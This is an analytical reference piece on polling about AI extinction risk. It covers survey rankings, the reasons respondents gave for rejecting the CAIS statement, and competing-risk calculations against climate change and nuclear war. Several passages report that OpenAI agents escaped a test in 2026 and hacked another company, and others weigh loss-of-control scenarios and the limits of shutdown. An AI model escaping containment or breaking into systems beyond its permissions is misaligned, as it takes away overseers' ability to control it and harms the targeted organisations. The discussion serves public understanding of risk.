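The American figures don't show the same advantage for lists. In August 2025, 16% of people chose AI from YouGov's list, and that December 24% named it without a list in the Observatory's survey. Most of that difference disappears after adjusting for how many answers each person gave. AI made up about 8% of the choices on YouGov's list, and also about 8% of the Observatory's answers if everyone there named three causes. Prolific's users may also know more about AI than other Americans. The Observatory asked about the next 100 years, whereas YouGov set no period, which favors dangers like asteroids that are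 rare in any one century. A list may have raised AI's figure in 2023 because the idea was still unfamiliar, and may have less effect now that more people think of AI without a prompt.

### Why a low rank can go with a high probability

Where people rank AI is a poor guide to how likely they think it is to cause extinction. Suppose two people estimate the chance of extinction this century from four causes, judging each cause separately.

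| Cause | His estimate | Her estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 25% | 0.001% |
| Pandemic | 20% | 0.0005% |
| Climate change | 18% | 0.0001% |
| AI | 15% | 0.002% |

When asked for three causes of extinction, he leaves AI out because he ranks it fourth, while she names it first. The Observatory would therefore count her as aware of the risk and him as unaware, although he thinks extinction from AI is 7,500 times as likely as she does.

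If the four dangers are independent, his estimates put the chance of surviving all of them this century at 0.75 × 0.80 × 0.82 × 0.85, or about 42%. Under the same assumption, anyone who ranks AI fourth and gives it 15% must give each of the other three more than 15%, which implies at least a 48% chance of extinction from the four together. Few people give estimates that high when asked about extinction in general. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of college graduates, the median for all causes was 5%.

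This makes two of Rethink Priorities' results harder to reconcile. In April 2023, only 4% of Americans thought AI was the most likely cause of extinction, but in June about half gave it at least a 15% chance of causing extinction. Both can be right only if a great many Americans expect extinction from something and see AI as one of several strong candidates. It seems more likely that respondents judged AI on its own.

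British polling shows that the ranking of causes can change without much change in how many people expect extinction. Between early 2022 and 2023, the share of Britons who chose AI as one of the most likely causes rose from 7% to 17%, but the share who thought an extinction event likely in their lifetime stayed between 9% and 11%. In January 2022, 23% of Britons said that humans would never die out, yet only 14% answered "don't know" when YouGov asked for the most likely causes, so at least 9% must have picked a cause for an event they had ruled out.

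Readers of the Existential Risk Observatory's post made similar objections. One pointed out that participants may know the arguments about AI and still think three other dangers are more likely, and that people who put AI in their top three may give it very different probabilities. Otto agreed with both points but doubted that they mattered much, since he thinks very few people have three other serious worries about extinction. The British study gives some reason to disagree, because most of its respondents easily named three causes, and climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics could fill all three spaces.

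Otto also said he prefers this method to asking for probabilities because, when the Observatory asked for them, many people gave a number, sometimes a high one, even if they saw no danger from AI. Free recall avoids that problem. It measures whether the idea of extinction brings AI to mind, but it doesn't measure how many people see a non-trivial chance that AI will cause it.

### Forecasters who put AI first

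By contrast, *Artificial General Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Human Risk Perception* (Mandel, 2023), a preprint that had not been peer reviewed, reports that people perceive a greater risk of catastrophe or extinction from advanced AI than from any other existential threat. It also reports that experts and non-experts agree on this.

Most of his evidence comes from forecasters. In July 2023, volunteers on the forecasting website Metaculus gave AI a 41% chance of being responsible if a global catastrophe occurred, compared with 33% for nuclear war, 27% for biotechnology, 5% for climate change or attempts to engineer the climate, and 3% for nanotechnology. These figures add up to 109% because each comes from a separate question with its own group of forecasters, but the excess is far too small to explain AI's lead over climate change.

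His other source is the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament. Superforecasters gave a median chance of extinction by 2100 of 0.38% from AI and 0.074% from nuclear technology. AI experts gave 3% for AI, while nuclear experts gave 0.55% for nuclear technology. In both comparisons, the estimate for AI was more than five times the estimate for nuclear technology.

Mandel's evidence doesn't support his conclusion that the public, too, sees AI as the greatest danger. His only figure for the public is the 2% median for extinction from AI among the institute's 912 college graduates, which he notes is close to the experts' figures. Ranking AI would also require the graduates' estimates for dangers such as nuclear war and pandemics, which he doesn't give. Their median for all causes was 5%, so they could have rated another danger above 2%. His paper shows that forecasters and specialists put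 AI first, which is consistent with polls showing that the public doesn't.

Superforecasters rank AI as the most likely cause of human extinction, but put the chance at well under 1%. Ordinary Americans rank it below several other dangers, yet their median estimate in June 2023 was 15%. One reason may be that superforecasters distinguish more sharply between killing billions of people and killing everyone, while many members of the public may simply name the worst war they can imagine. The estimated risk from AI was only slightly higher than that from nuclear dangers when Metaculus asked about a global catastrophe, but about five times as high in the tournament's question about extinction.

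### Fear of AI and fear of climate change

AI ranks much higher in surveys that ask what frightens people in general. Chapman University in California surveys Americans' fears every year, usually with 1,000 to 1,200 respondents and a margin of error of about 4 points, according to its *What are Americans really afraid of?*. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* reports that in the 2026 edition, conducted in the spring, the fear that AI would harm the political process came third, behind corrupt government officials and another world war. The fear that AI would hurt the economy came seventh, while climate change was near the bottom of the top 25.

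This was the first time AI had reached the top ten, but part of its rise may come from a change in the questions. Chapman University's alphabetical list for 2025 had only one fear under artificial intelligence, that it would replace people at work, which frightened 49.2% of Americans. The 2026 survey also covered AI's harm to politics, the economy, the environment and personal relationships, so AI had more chances to rank highly.

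None of these fears is about extinction, and AI ranks differently against climate change when pollsters ask about extinction instead. In Chapman's 2025 survey, more Americans feared AI replacing workers than feared climate change affecting the place where they live (41.5%). But when YouGov asked that August what was most likely to cause human extinction, twice as many chose climate change as chose AI. Someone can hold both views if she expects AI to take her job within a few years and climate change to wipe out humanity in the distant future.

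## Reasons people give for and against taking the risk seriously

In June 2023, an estimated 59% of American adults agreed with the CAIS statement and 26% disagreed, according to Rethink Priorities' *New surveys find that most Americans support AI regulation* (2023). The report also found that 58% supported the statement and 22% opposed it.

In the same poll, 26% of adults disagreed with the statement, but only 13% put the chance of extinction from AI at exactly zero. So at least half of those who disagreed gave a chance above zero and had some other objection.

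### The August 2023 study

Moss and Sleegers (2023), in *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, asked 1,101 American adults on Prolific whether they agreed with the statement and had them briefly explain their answer. None had taken part in Rethink Priorities' earlier surveys about AI. The researchers set aside everyone who agreed, took neither side or had no opinion, leaving 342 people who disagreed, which they report as 31.2%. This figure doesn't show that disagreement had grown since June, because the sample was unweighted and the median age of those who disagreed was only 30.

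One researcher sorted the 342 explanations by theme, then Moss reviewed and coded them a second time. An explanation could count towards several themes, so the shares below add up to 107%.

| Theme | Share of those who disagreed | Approximate number of people | One respondent's words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% | 123 | "It's not nuclear war bad" |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% | 80 | "The risk of extinction from A.I. is overblown" |
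| AI is not yet a threat | 21.6% | 74 | "It is unlikely to happen anytime soon" |
| AI will be under human control | 8.8% | 30 | "AI will always rely on humans" |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% | 30 | "I think AI technology should be embraced" |
| AI is not capable of it | 5.0% | 17 | "I don't think that AI can have consciousness" |
| The fear is science fiction | 2.9% | 10 | "I think these people watch a little too many sci fi movies" |
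| AI has no physical form | 0.6% | 2 | "how it could possibly achieve it without a physical body" |

The sample is small, so the margin of error on the largest share is about 5 points. "Other priorities" is clearly the most common theme, but the next two are effectively tied.

The coders counted only what a comment explicitly said. Someone who wrote that AI was nothing to worry about probably didn't expect it to kill everyone, but the coders wouldn't have counted that comment under "AI will not cause extinction". So at least 23.4% of these people held that belief. Some who held it still worried about other harms. One commenter thought governments using AI against their own citizens were a much bigger danger than AI going rogue.

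In an online discussion of the study, Moss explained that the 23% who doubted that AI could cause extinction were a share only of those who disagreed with the statement, not of the whole public. Moss added that the June poll had measured disbelief more directly. In that poll, about 30% of adults put the chance of extinction at 0 to 4%, so about 70% put it at 5% or more. Yet only 59% agreed with the statement that reducing the risk should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. At least one adult in ten therefore saw a chance of 5% or more and still didn't agree with the statement.

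Moss and Sleegers warn that some respondents may have come up with their reasons after forming their opinion, and that others might still disagree even if someone answered their objection. One reader suspected that people mostly go by whether others like them are worried, and that too many of those warning about AI were "nerdy white men". Moss doubted this because Rethink Priorities had found that women were more likely than men to expect harm from AI and to support a pause.

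### Objections to the comparison

Many of the comments about other priorities said that AI was less serious than pandemics or nuclear war, the two examples in the CAIS statement. The statement calls for AI to be a priority "alongside" those dangers, and Moss and Sleegers point out that people can read this in several ways. It might mean that AI matters just as much, that it belongs in roughly the same class, or only that it should be one of governments' priorities. Someone who reads it the first way can reject the statement and still want governments to do a great deal about AI.

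But the wording can't explain all of these comments, because climate change came up particularly often and the statement doesn't mention it. One reader argued that leaving it out had made the statement seem right-wing and made people defensive. Another guessed that including it would have annoyed both people on the right who dislike the subject and people on the left who would feel the comparison belittled it. Moss said nobody knew which way the effect went or how large it was. A pollster could find out by adding climate change to the statement for a random half of the sample.

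Younger people were more likely to raise other priorities. Among respondents below the median age of 30, 43.3% did so, compared with 27.8% of those above it. If age made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 0.27% of the time. Moss and Sleegers looked for differences between several groups, which makes a chance finding more likely, but this one would remain statistically significant after the usual correction for as many as 18 comparisons. They still want a larger study to confirm it.

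Older respondents were more likely than younger ones to say that AI would not cause extinction (28.4% vs. 19.1%), though this difference is barely statistically significant even before correcting for the other comparisons the researchers tested. If both differences are real, younger people who rejected the statement were less likely than older ones to deny the danger and more likely to rank it below something else. That would fit the 2023 polls in which younger Americans were the most worried about AI ending humanity.

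Some respondents argued that another catastrophe would come sooner, which is different from saying that it matters more. People's priorities may also have changed since 2023.

### "Not yet"

About one in five of those who disagreed said that AI was not yet a threat. The press release gives 7.9%, but that is the share who mentioned both this and other priorities. Moss and Sleegers noticed that many of these people concluded that nobody needed to worry about it now just because AI couldn't cause extinction now.

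That conclusion needs at least two further assumptions, which most respondents left out: that AI won't become dangerous soon, and that people will be able to deal with the problem quickly once it does. Suppose dangerous AI is 20 years away. If safeguards take five years to develop, people can wait 15 years before they start. If safeguards take 30 years, people should have started ten years ago, even though the danger is still far off.

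Some of the comments describe AI as it was in 2023. One person said it was "just taking information and rewriting it", and another complained that Siri couldn't even take down a text message reliably. In 2026, OpenAI's agents did more than rewrite information when they escaped a test and hacked another company.

But hacking a company is very far from killing eight billion people, and a respondent could accept everything that happened in 2026 and still say that extinction isn't close. Expert forecasts partly support this view. Even assuming rapid progress, the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity at only 1% by 2030, but at 10% by 2100. It is therefore easier to defend the view that extinction won't happen this decade than one respondent's claim that AI won't pose an extinction-level threat within the next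 century.

The second assumption, that people could respond quickly, looks weaker after the hack. People can't respond to a problem until they notice it, and neither company knew about the hack at first, according to The Straits Times. A single incident doesn't show how often this would happen.

One respondent remembered writing a research paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, "and here we are 39 years later". It's reasonable to be wary of a warning repeated for decades, but 39 years without a disaster count only against people who predicted one within that time. Hardly anyone who fears AI today thinks 1980s computers could have wiped us out, so we should expect those years to have been uneventful whether or not much more capable machines would be dangerous.

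### "Under our control"

Most respondents who thought AI would stay under human control reasoned that people make and program it, so it can do only what people tell it to do. A smaller number trusted regulation or careful design. One admitted to not fully understanding AI and wondered why somebody couldn't just switch off the computer.

Moss and Sleegers think many of these comments rest on misunderstandings, and the point about programming does. Developers write the software that trains a language model, but not rules for everything the model will do. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model's output fits the examples and feedback it receives, and developers then have to test the model to find out how it behaves. Another respondent argued that companies can clearly control exactly what AI does, since they filter out illegal and sexual content. But blocking some kinds of output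 doesn't enable a company to predict all the others. OpenAI's agents escaped from the test, which shows that the company couldn't control exactly what they did.

Other respondents made a more careful claim. One wrote that AI would not become a larger problem as long as people "handled [it] correctly from the get-go". The agents' escape in 2026 is consistent with that, since OpenAI may have handled them badly. Switching a system off is also a safeguard, but only if someone notices the danger in time, can reach every computer the system is running on, and is willing to give up whatever it was doing for them.

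This more careful claim is a poor reason to reject the CAIS statement. If our safety depends on handling AI correctly, making sure we do so sounds like a priority. To disagree, a respondent would also have to believe that companies and governments would handle it correctly anyway. Few Americans seem to trust the companies that much. In September 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none.

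A month later, about eight in ten adults said in a poll by The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC that it was extremely or very important for the US government to ensure that AI stays under human control (Boston 25 News, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). This figure doesn't show how many people expect humans to lose control. Most people would also say it's very important for the government to keep drinking water safe, even though many of them drink tap water without worrying.

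### "Not capable"

The 17 or so people who said that AI was not capable of causing extinction gave different reasons. Some thought it wasn't intelligent or independent enough. That was a reasonable description of the chatbots most people had tried by the summer of 2023, but it could stop being true as the systems improve. Others said that AI has no consciousness or emotions and would therefore have no reason to take over.

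A machine could hurt people without wanting to, which their argument rules out. A chess program can beat you without wanting to win, and a system pursuing some other goal could do a lot of damage along the way. People established that OpenAI's agents had broken into another company without having to settle whether the agents were conscious.

A better version of the objection is that anyone who expects AI to destroy us should explain why it would. People who have set out to destroy other groups have had motives such as hatred, fear or greed. Even with a motive, AI would need the means. One of the two respondents who mentioned AI's lack of a body asked both why AI would want us extinct and how it could manage it.

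An AI system wouldn't need a body, because it could act through the internet or through people it had paid or deceived. But to kill everyone, it would have to overcome resistance all over the world, and hacking into a company is weak evidence that any system could do that. Many Americans seem to make a similar distinction. In the ABC News poll that The Pulse of NH reported, far more people saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems than of human extinction.

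### Benefits and science fiction

AI's benefits aren't an obvious reason to disagree with a statement about extinction, and respondents mentioned them for different reasons. Some accepted that AI was dangerous but thought it would do a lot of good if people controlled it. Others disliked the pessimism. One comment, a polished list of AI's advantages for business and healthcare, reads as though a chatbot may have written it.

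One respondent suggested that AI might improve our chances of survival. Suppose that the chance of extinction from all other causes is 10%, and that AI would reduce it to 6% (by speeding up vaccine research, say) while adding a 2% risk of its own. If the dangers are independent, the total chance with AI is 1 − 0.94 × 0.98, or about 7.9%, which is lower than the 10% without it. That is a good argument against giving up AI altogether. But the CAIS statement is only a call to reduce the risk from AI, and removing AI's own 2% would lower the total further, to 6%.

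In April 2023, Rethink Priorities estimated that 48% of adults expected AI to do more good than harm, and 31% more harm than good. More recent polls are gloomier. Gallup (2026) reports that only 9% of Americans think AI does more good than harm, while 39% think it does more harm and 52% say the two are equal. The share who see more harm had fallen from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025 before rising again. Among adults under 30, it rose from 30% in 2023 to 47% in 2026, so an appeal to AI's benefits would probably persuade fewer young people today.

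Only ten respondents dismissed the danger as science fiction. This surprised one reader of the study, who had seen people in the effective altruism movement worry a lot about sounding like science fiction when they talk about AI. Other respondents may have seen the danger that way without writing it down, and one quoted under "control" spoke of "catastrophic fairy tales".

### Misuse and AI that acts on its own

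Researchers have published much less about why people take the risk seriously. Moss and Sleegers didn't code the comments of people who agreed with the CAIS statement. Many of those comments only repeated that AI was risky, and people who took neither side mostly said they didn't know enough. Later pollsters have asked people what kind of harm they have in mind.

In September 2026, Quinnipiac asked Americans whether they were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so. Fifty-two percent chose people using AI, 33% chose autonomous agents, 12% gave no opinion, and 2% volunteered that there would be no harm to humanity. The poll covered 1,202 adults and had a margin of error of 3.5 points, according to Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI's Potential Threat to Humanity*, so the 19-point gap is far too large to be due to chance.

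In the same poll, 73% of Americans were concerned about AI threatening human survival. Only 33% chose autonomous agents as the greater concern, so at least 40% of adults were concerned about human survival but didn't choose them. That is more than half of everyone who was concerned. The scenario that many AI researchers talk about, in which a system escapes human control and acts against people, therefore can't be the main worry of most of the 73%.

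Many of the 52% who chose misuse could still worry about the other danger, because Quinnipiac made people choose one even if they feared both almost equally. In the CBS News poll from the week before, more than half of Americans worried about each danger, so some must have worried about both.

Misuse is also an easier danger to believe in, because everyone knows that people start wars and commit crimes. Someone who thinks AI will always do what it's told has even more reason to worry about who gives the orders. The respondents who said in 2023 that AI would always be under human control could have chosen misuse in 2026 without changing their minds. But "harm to humanity" covers much more than extinction, and Quinnipiac didn't ask how bad people expected the harm to be. Someone picturing a terrorist who uses AI to design a virus could give the same answer as someone picturing a wave of online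 fraud.

Neither of Quinnipiac's options clearly covers accidents. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 69.5% of Americans agreed that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes, while 51.7% agreed that it would have valuable ones, and 59.4% thought it would "cross boundaries that should not be crossed". These answers don't mention extinction, but they suggest that many people expect harm that neither humans nor AI intend.

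### What people say in their own words

When people can explain their distrust of AI freely, they often bring up everyday problems. In August 2025, two thirds of Americans didn't trust AI to be safe, according to Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), and one of the main reasons they gave in their own words was that it produces inaccurate results. But a respondent in the 2023 study argued that because AI makes things up, it would probably never be in a position to cause extinction. Both can be right, because unreliable software is unlikely to take over the world but can do a lot of harm if people put it in charge of something important.

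The people The Associated Press interviewed for its October 2026 poll also talked mostly about ordinary life. One worried that AI would make people lazy and weaken their personal connections. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver from rural Minnesota, was most concerned about jobs, including his own, and could imagine self-driving trucks on the motorway around the clock. He also mentioned *The Terminator*, the film in which, as he put it, robots "came back and killed everybody". He said people relate to that, though he didn't know how things would turn out and felt there was nothing he could do about it. His comments show that one person can have both a distant fear and an immediate one, but interviews with people chosen by a journalist can't show how common a view is.

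## The argument that another catastrophe will come first

Some people dismiss the danger from AI because they expect something else to wipe out humanity first. One person in the August 2023 study wrote that environmental change would make us extinct "way way sooner than AI could even begin to try". Another called climate change "a closer problem". Moss and Sleegers had no separate category for such comments, so their study doesn't show how common the argument is.

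If the argument is right, someone could accept that AI is capable of killing everyone and still think it almost certainly won't, because another catastrophe will have driven humans extinct first.

### Sooner, likelier or more urgent

The comments mix three claims. Some respondents said another danger would strike sooner. Some said other dangers were more probable, and one called pandemics and resource wars "much more realistic threats". Others said another danger deserved attention first, and one of them wanted resources for AI to go to climate change instead.

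Any of these can be true without the other two. Suppose an island's volcano has a 1% chance of destroying it within ten years and will then go dormant. The sea can't flood the island in the next 50 years, but has a 60% chance of doing so after that. A disease has a 0.5% chance of killing the islanders a century from now, but a cheap vaccine would prevent it. The volcano would strike soonest, and the sea is the most likely to destroy the island. But if nobody can do anything about the volcano or the sea, the islanders should start with the vaccine.

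The careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours also bases a problem's priority on more than its chance of causing extinction. In *The public is more concerned about AI causing extinction than we thought*, 80,000 Hours lists climate change among the world's most pressing problems, although it doesn't think climate change is very likely to cause extinction. It also gives more weight to problems that get less attention than they deserve.

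Only the claim about timing could make extinction from AI less likely, and only if the earlier disaster actually happens. The islanders can be sure that any eruption would come before the flood, but there is a 99% chance that the volcano won't erupt and they will still face the flood.

### How much other dangers lower the chance

Statisticians call risks "competing" when whichever happens first prevents the others. A man who dies in a car crash at 50 can't die of cancer at 70, so more dangerous roads slightly reduce deaths from cancer.

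The following calculation is this reference's own, and its inputs are assumptions. Let *a* be the yearly rate at which AI would end humanity and *b* the yearly rate for everything else. If both rates are constant and the dangers are independent, the chance that AI strikes first within T years is:

a/(a + b) × (1 − e^(−(a + b)T))

The part in the second set of brackets is the chance that something ends humanity within T years. The fraction is AI's share of that chance, and it stays the same from year to year because neither rate changes.

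Suppose AI would have a 15% chance of ending humanity within a century if it were the only threat, and all other threats together would have a 20% chance if AI posed none. The 15% is the median answer from the June 2023 poll, extended from 2100 to a full century. At constant rates, the risk is about 0.16% a year from AI and 0.22% from everything else. The chance of surviving both for a century is 0.85 × 0.80, or 68%, which leaves a 32% chance of extinction. AI accounts for 42% of the combined rate, so the chance that it ends humanity before anything else does is 42% of 32%, or about 13.5%.

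The chance falls by only 1.5 percentage points because the other dangers change the outcome only when they strike before AI would have. Both would strike in 15% × 20%, or 3%, of cases, and the other danger would come first in about half of those.

| Chance that everything else, alone, ends humanity within a century | Chance that AI ends it first |
|---|---|
| 0% | 15% |
| 20% | 13.5% |
| 50% | 10.9% |
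| 80% | 7.6% |
| 99% | 3.4% |

Even if the other dangers had a 99% chance of killing everyone this century, AI would still have a 3.4% chance of doing it first. For AI's chance to fall below 1%, the other dangers would need about a 15% chance of ending humanity every year. Humanity would then last about six years on average, and its chance of surviving those dangers for a century would be about one in ten million.

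The effect is also small for people who start with a lower estimate. If the risk from the other dangers is 20%, someone who puts the chance from AI alone at 1% should lower that to about 0.9%. An estimate of 11% would fall to 9.9%, just below a 10% threshold, but the person's belief would hardly change.

Some answers to the June 2023 poll may need no adjustment, because a person who thought carefully about the question would already have allowed for another catastrophe coming first. The reduction applies only to answers from people who judged AI as if it were the only danger.

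### A disaster that stops AI without killing everyone

A better argument for the respondents' view is that a war or climate disaster wouldn't have to kill everyone to prevent AI from doing so. If a nuclear war destroyed enough power stations and chip factories, it could end AI development and still leave billions of people alive.

The formula also works if *b* is the rate of all disasters that would permanently stop AI development, whether or not anyone survives them. If the chance of such a disaster within a century is 30%, the chance of extinction from AI falls from 15% to about 12.7%, which is a bigger reduction than in the first example but still a small one.

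The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament suggests that 30% is too high. According to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert saw a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100, and the median superforecaster saw a 9% chance. The tournament counted an event as a catastrophe if it killed more than a tenth of humanity within five years. These estimates include catastrophes caused by AI itself, and many of the others might not stop AI development for good. If every catastrophe did stop it for good, and the chances applied to a full century, a 20% chance of catastrophe would lower the chance of extinction from AI to 13.5%, and a 9% chance would lower it to 14.3%.

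A temporary halt to AI would help less, because the danger could return once people had rebuilt. How long that took would depend partly on what other disasters had occurred. In *Climate Endgame*, a paper on worst-case scenarios, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) argue that climate change could undermine humanity's ability to recover from another disaster, such as a nuclear war. A halt to AI might then last much longer.

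### Rates that change over time

Assuming a constant rate works fairly well for some natural dangers, but not for dangers that people create. In *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, a study by the research organisation RAND for the US Department of Homeland Security, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) expect the risk from asteroids and supervolcanoes to stay the same or fall over the next decade. They think human activity is increasing the risks from nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. They consider the risk from AI too uncertain to say with any confidence how much it will change.

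Many respondents thought AI was harmless for now but could become dangerous later, which gives other disasters more time to happen first. Suppose AI can't cause extinction for the next 50 years and its whole 15% chance falls in the 50 years after that, while the other dangers still have a 20% chance spread evenly over the century. The chance that AI ends humanity first is then about 12.7%, compared with 13.5% if AI is dangerous from the start.

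An even longer head start can't reduce the chance much further. If every other disaster that was going to happen came before AI became dangerous, people would survive in 80% of cases, and AI would end humanity in 15% of those, or 12% overall. With a 30% chance of a disaster that permanently stops AI, the figure is 10.5%. As long as the dangers are independent, changing their timing can't lower these figures.

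Even this most favourable version of the "way way sooner" argument works only if another catastrophe is very likely. The chance of human extinction from AI would fall from 15% to below 1% only if the other dangers had more than a 93% chance of ending humanity, or at least AI development, before AI became dangerous.

### Dangers that affect one another

The dangers probably aren't independent, and some connections between them strengthen the respondents' argument. Suppose governments are equally likely to be reckless or careful this century. If they are reckless, AI alone has a 30% chance of ending humanity, and all other dangers together have a 40% chance. If they are careful, neither has any chance. The averages are still 15% and 20%, but the chance that AI ends humanity first falls to 11.9%, because AI is dangerous only when other catastrophes are likely too.

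Similarly, forecasters in the tournament who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for biological risks and nuclear weapons. They may have thought the dangers had causes in common, or some people may be more pessimistic than others. Either way, anyone who uses the chance of a nuclear war to play down the risk from AI should check whether the reasons for expecting the war also make AI more dangerous.

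Other connections weaken the argument. Willis and colleagues conclude that AI amplifies existing catastrophic risks, including those from nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. If AI helped to start a nuclear war that killed everyone, the argument would count the war as coming first, even though AI had helped cause the extinction. In the original example, another danger strikes first in about 18.5% of cases. If a quarter of those disasters wouldn't have happened without AI, they would add 4.6 percentage points to AI's 13.5%. AI would then play a part in extinction in about 18% of cases, more than the 15% we started with.

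AI could also make other catastrophes less likely, as one respondent in the 2023 study suggested. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out that safe and powerful AI could automate many measures for preventing other disasters. If AI cut the chance of extinction from all other causes from 20% to 10%, the total chance of extinction would fall from 32% to 23.5%. But the chance that AI would end humanity first would rise from 13.5% to 14.3%, because another catastrophe would be less likely to do so before it.

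### Could climate change kill everyone?

Another danger could cause extinction first only if it could cause extinction at all. Climate change is the most important case, since respondents often mentioned it and it ranks high in surveys of likely causes.

Kemp and colleagues ask whether climate change could lead to worldwide societal collapse or even human extinction, and call the subject "dangerously underexplored". They worry most that warming could set off other disasters, such as famine, war and disease, which might make one another worse. In one fairly high-emissions scenario, about two billion people would live in extremely hot places by 2070, compared with 30 million when the paper came out.

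They also distinguish extinction from a global catastrophe, which they define as the loss of a quarter of the world's population along with severe disruption to systems such as the food supply. They argue that climate change could become catastrophic and that researchers should find out whether it could cause extinction, but they don't give a probability of extinction.

Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022), in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, agree that researchers should study such outcomes, but think they already get too much emphasis. About half of the scenario mentions in recent climate impact reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, refer to very high-emissions scenarios that the three consider implausible. They think 2.1 to 3.5°C of warming by 2100 is a more plausible high-end outcome. The projected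 damage from warming in that range is roughly 2 to 15% of the world economy in 2100, and even in a pessimistic scenario, income per person would more than double in most countries.

In *Reply to Burgess et al* (2022), Kemp, Xu and colleagues answer that temperatures could rise that far even without such high emissions, if the climate responds more strongly than expected or emissions continue for longer. They also distrust the economic models and argue that less warming could be catastrophic if societies are fragile. They list five stages at which things could go wrong, from emissions to how people respond, and calculate that a 99% chance of avoiding disaster at each stage would still leave about a 5% chance of disaster overall. This shows how small risks add up, but the 99% is an assumption, and the 5% is the chance of a catastrophe that people could survive.

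Willis and colleagues are less worried about extreme warming. They put the chance of more than 4°C of warming below 1%, and they expect 2°C to be catastrophic locally or regionally, but not globally. In their summary, they mention possible extinction from nuclear war and from asteroids or comets, but not from climate change.

80,000 Hours suggests that climate change may be a "risk factor" for other extinction threats, meaning that it could make them more likely or harder to survive. Kemp (2023) goes further and argues that "Is climate change an existential threat?" isn't a sensible question. *Climate Endgame* instead asks whether climate change would contribute significantly to the total risk. On that view, it makes little sense to treat climate change and AI as separate threats and ask which will come first, because people might be worse at controlling AI in a hotter world.

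None of this supports the claim that climate change will make us extinct "way way sooner" than AI. Kemp and colleagues, who take the possibility of extinction from climate change more seriously than most, complain that researchers usually stop their models at 2100 and so miss much of the worst warming. If climate change does end humanity, it may well take longer than a century.

People can still have good reasons to put climate change first. In the Associated Press (2022) report on *Climate Endgame*, the climate scientist Kim Cobb said that talk of extinction puts people off and that what is already happening is bad enough. Tim Lenton, who co-wrote the paper, said that research might rule out some of the worst scenarios, and that "we should all cheer up a bit" if it does.

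### Could nuclear war kill everyone?

Nuclear war fits the argument about timing much better, because countries already have the weapons and could use them tomorrow. One respondent in the 2023 study wrote that war "can wipe us out in an instant".

Experts disagree about whether nuclear war could cause human extinction. Willis and colleagues write that a nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people directly and billions indirectly, and that severe ecological damage could result in extinction. *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* argues that nuclear war is a catastrophic risk but not an existential one. Experts know even less about how likely a nuclear war is. Willis and colleagues found estimates of its probability over the rest of the century that ranged from negligible to more than 80%.

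Forecasters in the tournament thought nuclear weapons were far more likely to cause mass death than to cause extinction, defined there as fewer than 5,000 people left alive.

| By 2100 | Median superforecaster | Median nuclear expert |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years | 4% | 8% |
| Nuclear weapons cause extinction | 0.074% | 0.55% |

The superforecasters thought mass death was about 54 times as likely as extinction, and the experts about 15 times. Few forecasters ruled out extinction. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* reports that 10 of 161 gave nuclear extinction a chance of exactly zero, and 7 of 163 did so for AI.

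In Scientific American, a RAND scientist describes working with an engineer and a mathematician to study how AI might use nuclear war, pathogens or climate change to wipe out humanity. They found that it would be very hard, though not entirely out of the question. A war between countries that want to survive should be less likely to kill everyone than a deliberate attempt at extermination. But the finding is also a reason to doubt high estimates of the extinction risk from AI, so it doesn't settle which danger is greater.

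Nuclear war is therefore more likely to delay AI than to make us extinct before AI can. If the experts' 8% applied to a full century and every such war permanently ended AI development, the chance of extinction from AI would fall from 15% to 14.4%.

### An order of priorities

Someone who thinks nuclear war is more likely than AI to end humanity can reasonably want governments to deal with nuclear war first, if effort to prevent war does at least as much good as effort on AI and work on AI can wait. The same person could put climate change first without expecting it to kill everyone, because of the harm it will do to people who survive.

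Thinking that another catastrophe will probably come first doesn't make the chance of extinction from AI negligible. A person who would otherwise put that chance at 15% would have to believe that another catastrophe is almost certain to end humanity or AI development first, or that the dangers are connected in some unusual way, to lower it below 1%. Most people who think the chance is negligible need a different reason, such as believing that AI won't be able to kill everyone.

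## How far the belief goes with worry and priority

In June 2023, Rethink Priorities asked American adults how likely AI was to cause human extinction and how much they worried about AI's negative effects in their daily lives. The median answer to the first question was 15%, and an estimated 68% of adults worried "only a little bit" at most, including 24% who didn't worry at all. Since about half of adults put the chance of extinction at 15% or more, at least 18% gave a figure that high and worried no more than a little.

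The CAIS statement seems to have made little difference to everyday worry. Between April and June, the share who didn't worry at all fell from 27% to 24%, and the share who worried "a fair amount" rose from 21% to 24%. A randomly chosen adult in June had a 52% chance of being more worried than a randomly chosen adult in April (50% would mean no change).

The worry question didn't mention extinction, and many respondents may not have had it in mind. When the Pew Research Center (2026) asked Americans what type of AI they thought of first, 29% named chatbots and only 8% named robots or something from science fiction. Someone who thinks of AI as a chatbot could say it doesn't worry her day to day, yet give a high chance of human extinction when a pollster asks about it.

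### Worry since 2023

Later polls found much more worry, but they asked about it differently. In December 2025, 63% of voters told Fox News that they were extremely or very worried about AI, up 7 points in two years. So the figure was about 56% in late 2023, months after Rethink Priorities found that 68% of adults worried no more than a little. Worry probably didn't grow that fast, because YouGov found that concern about AI ending humanity fell slightly over the same months. More likely, people can be very worried about AI when a pollster raises the subject but rarely think about it otherwise.

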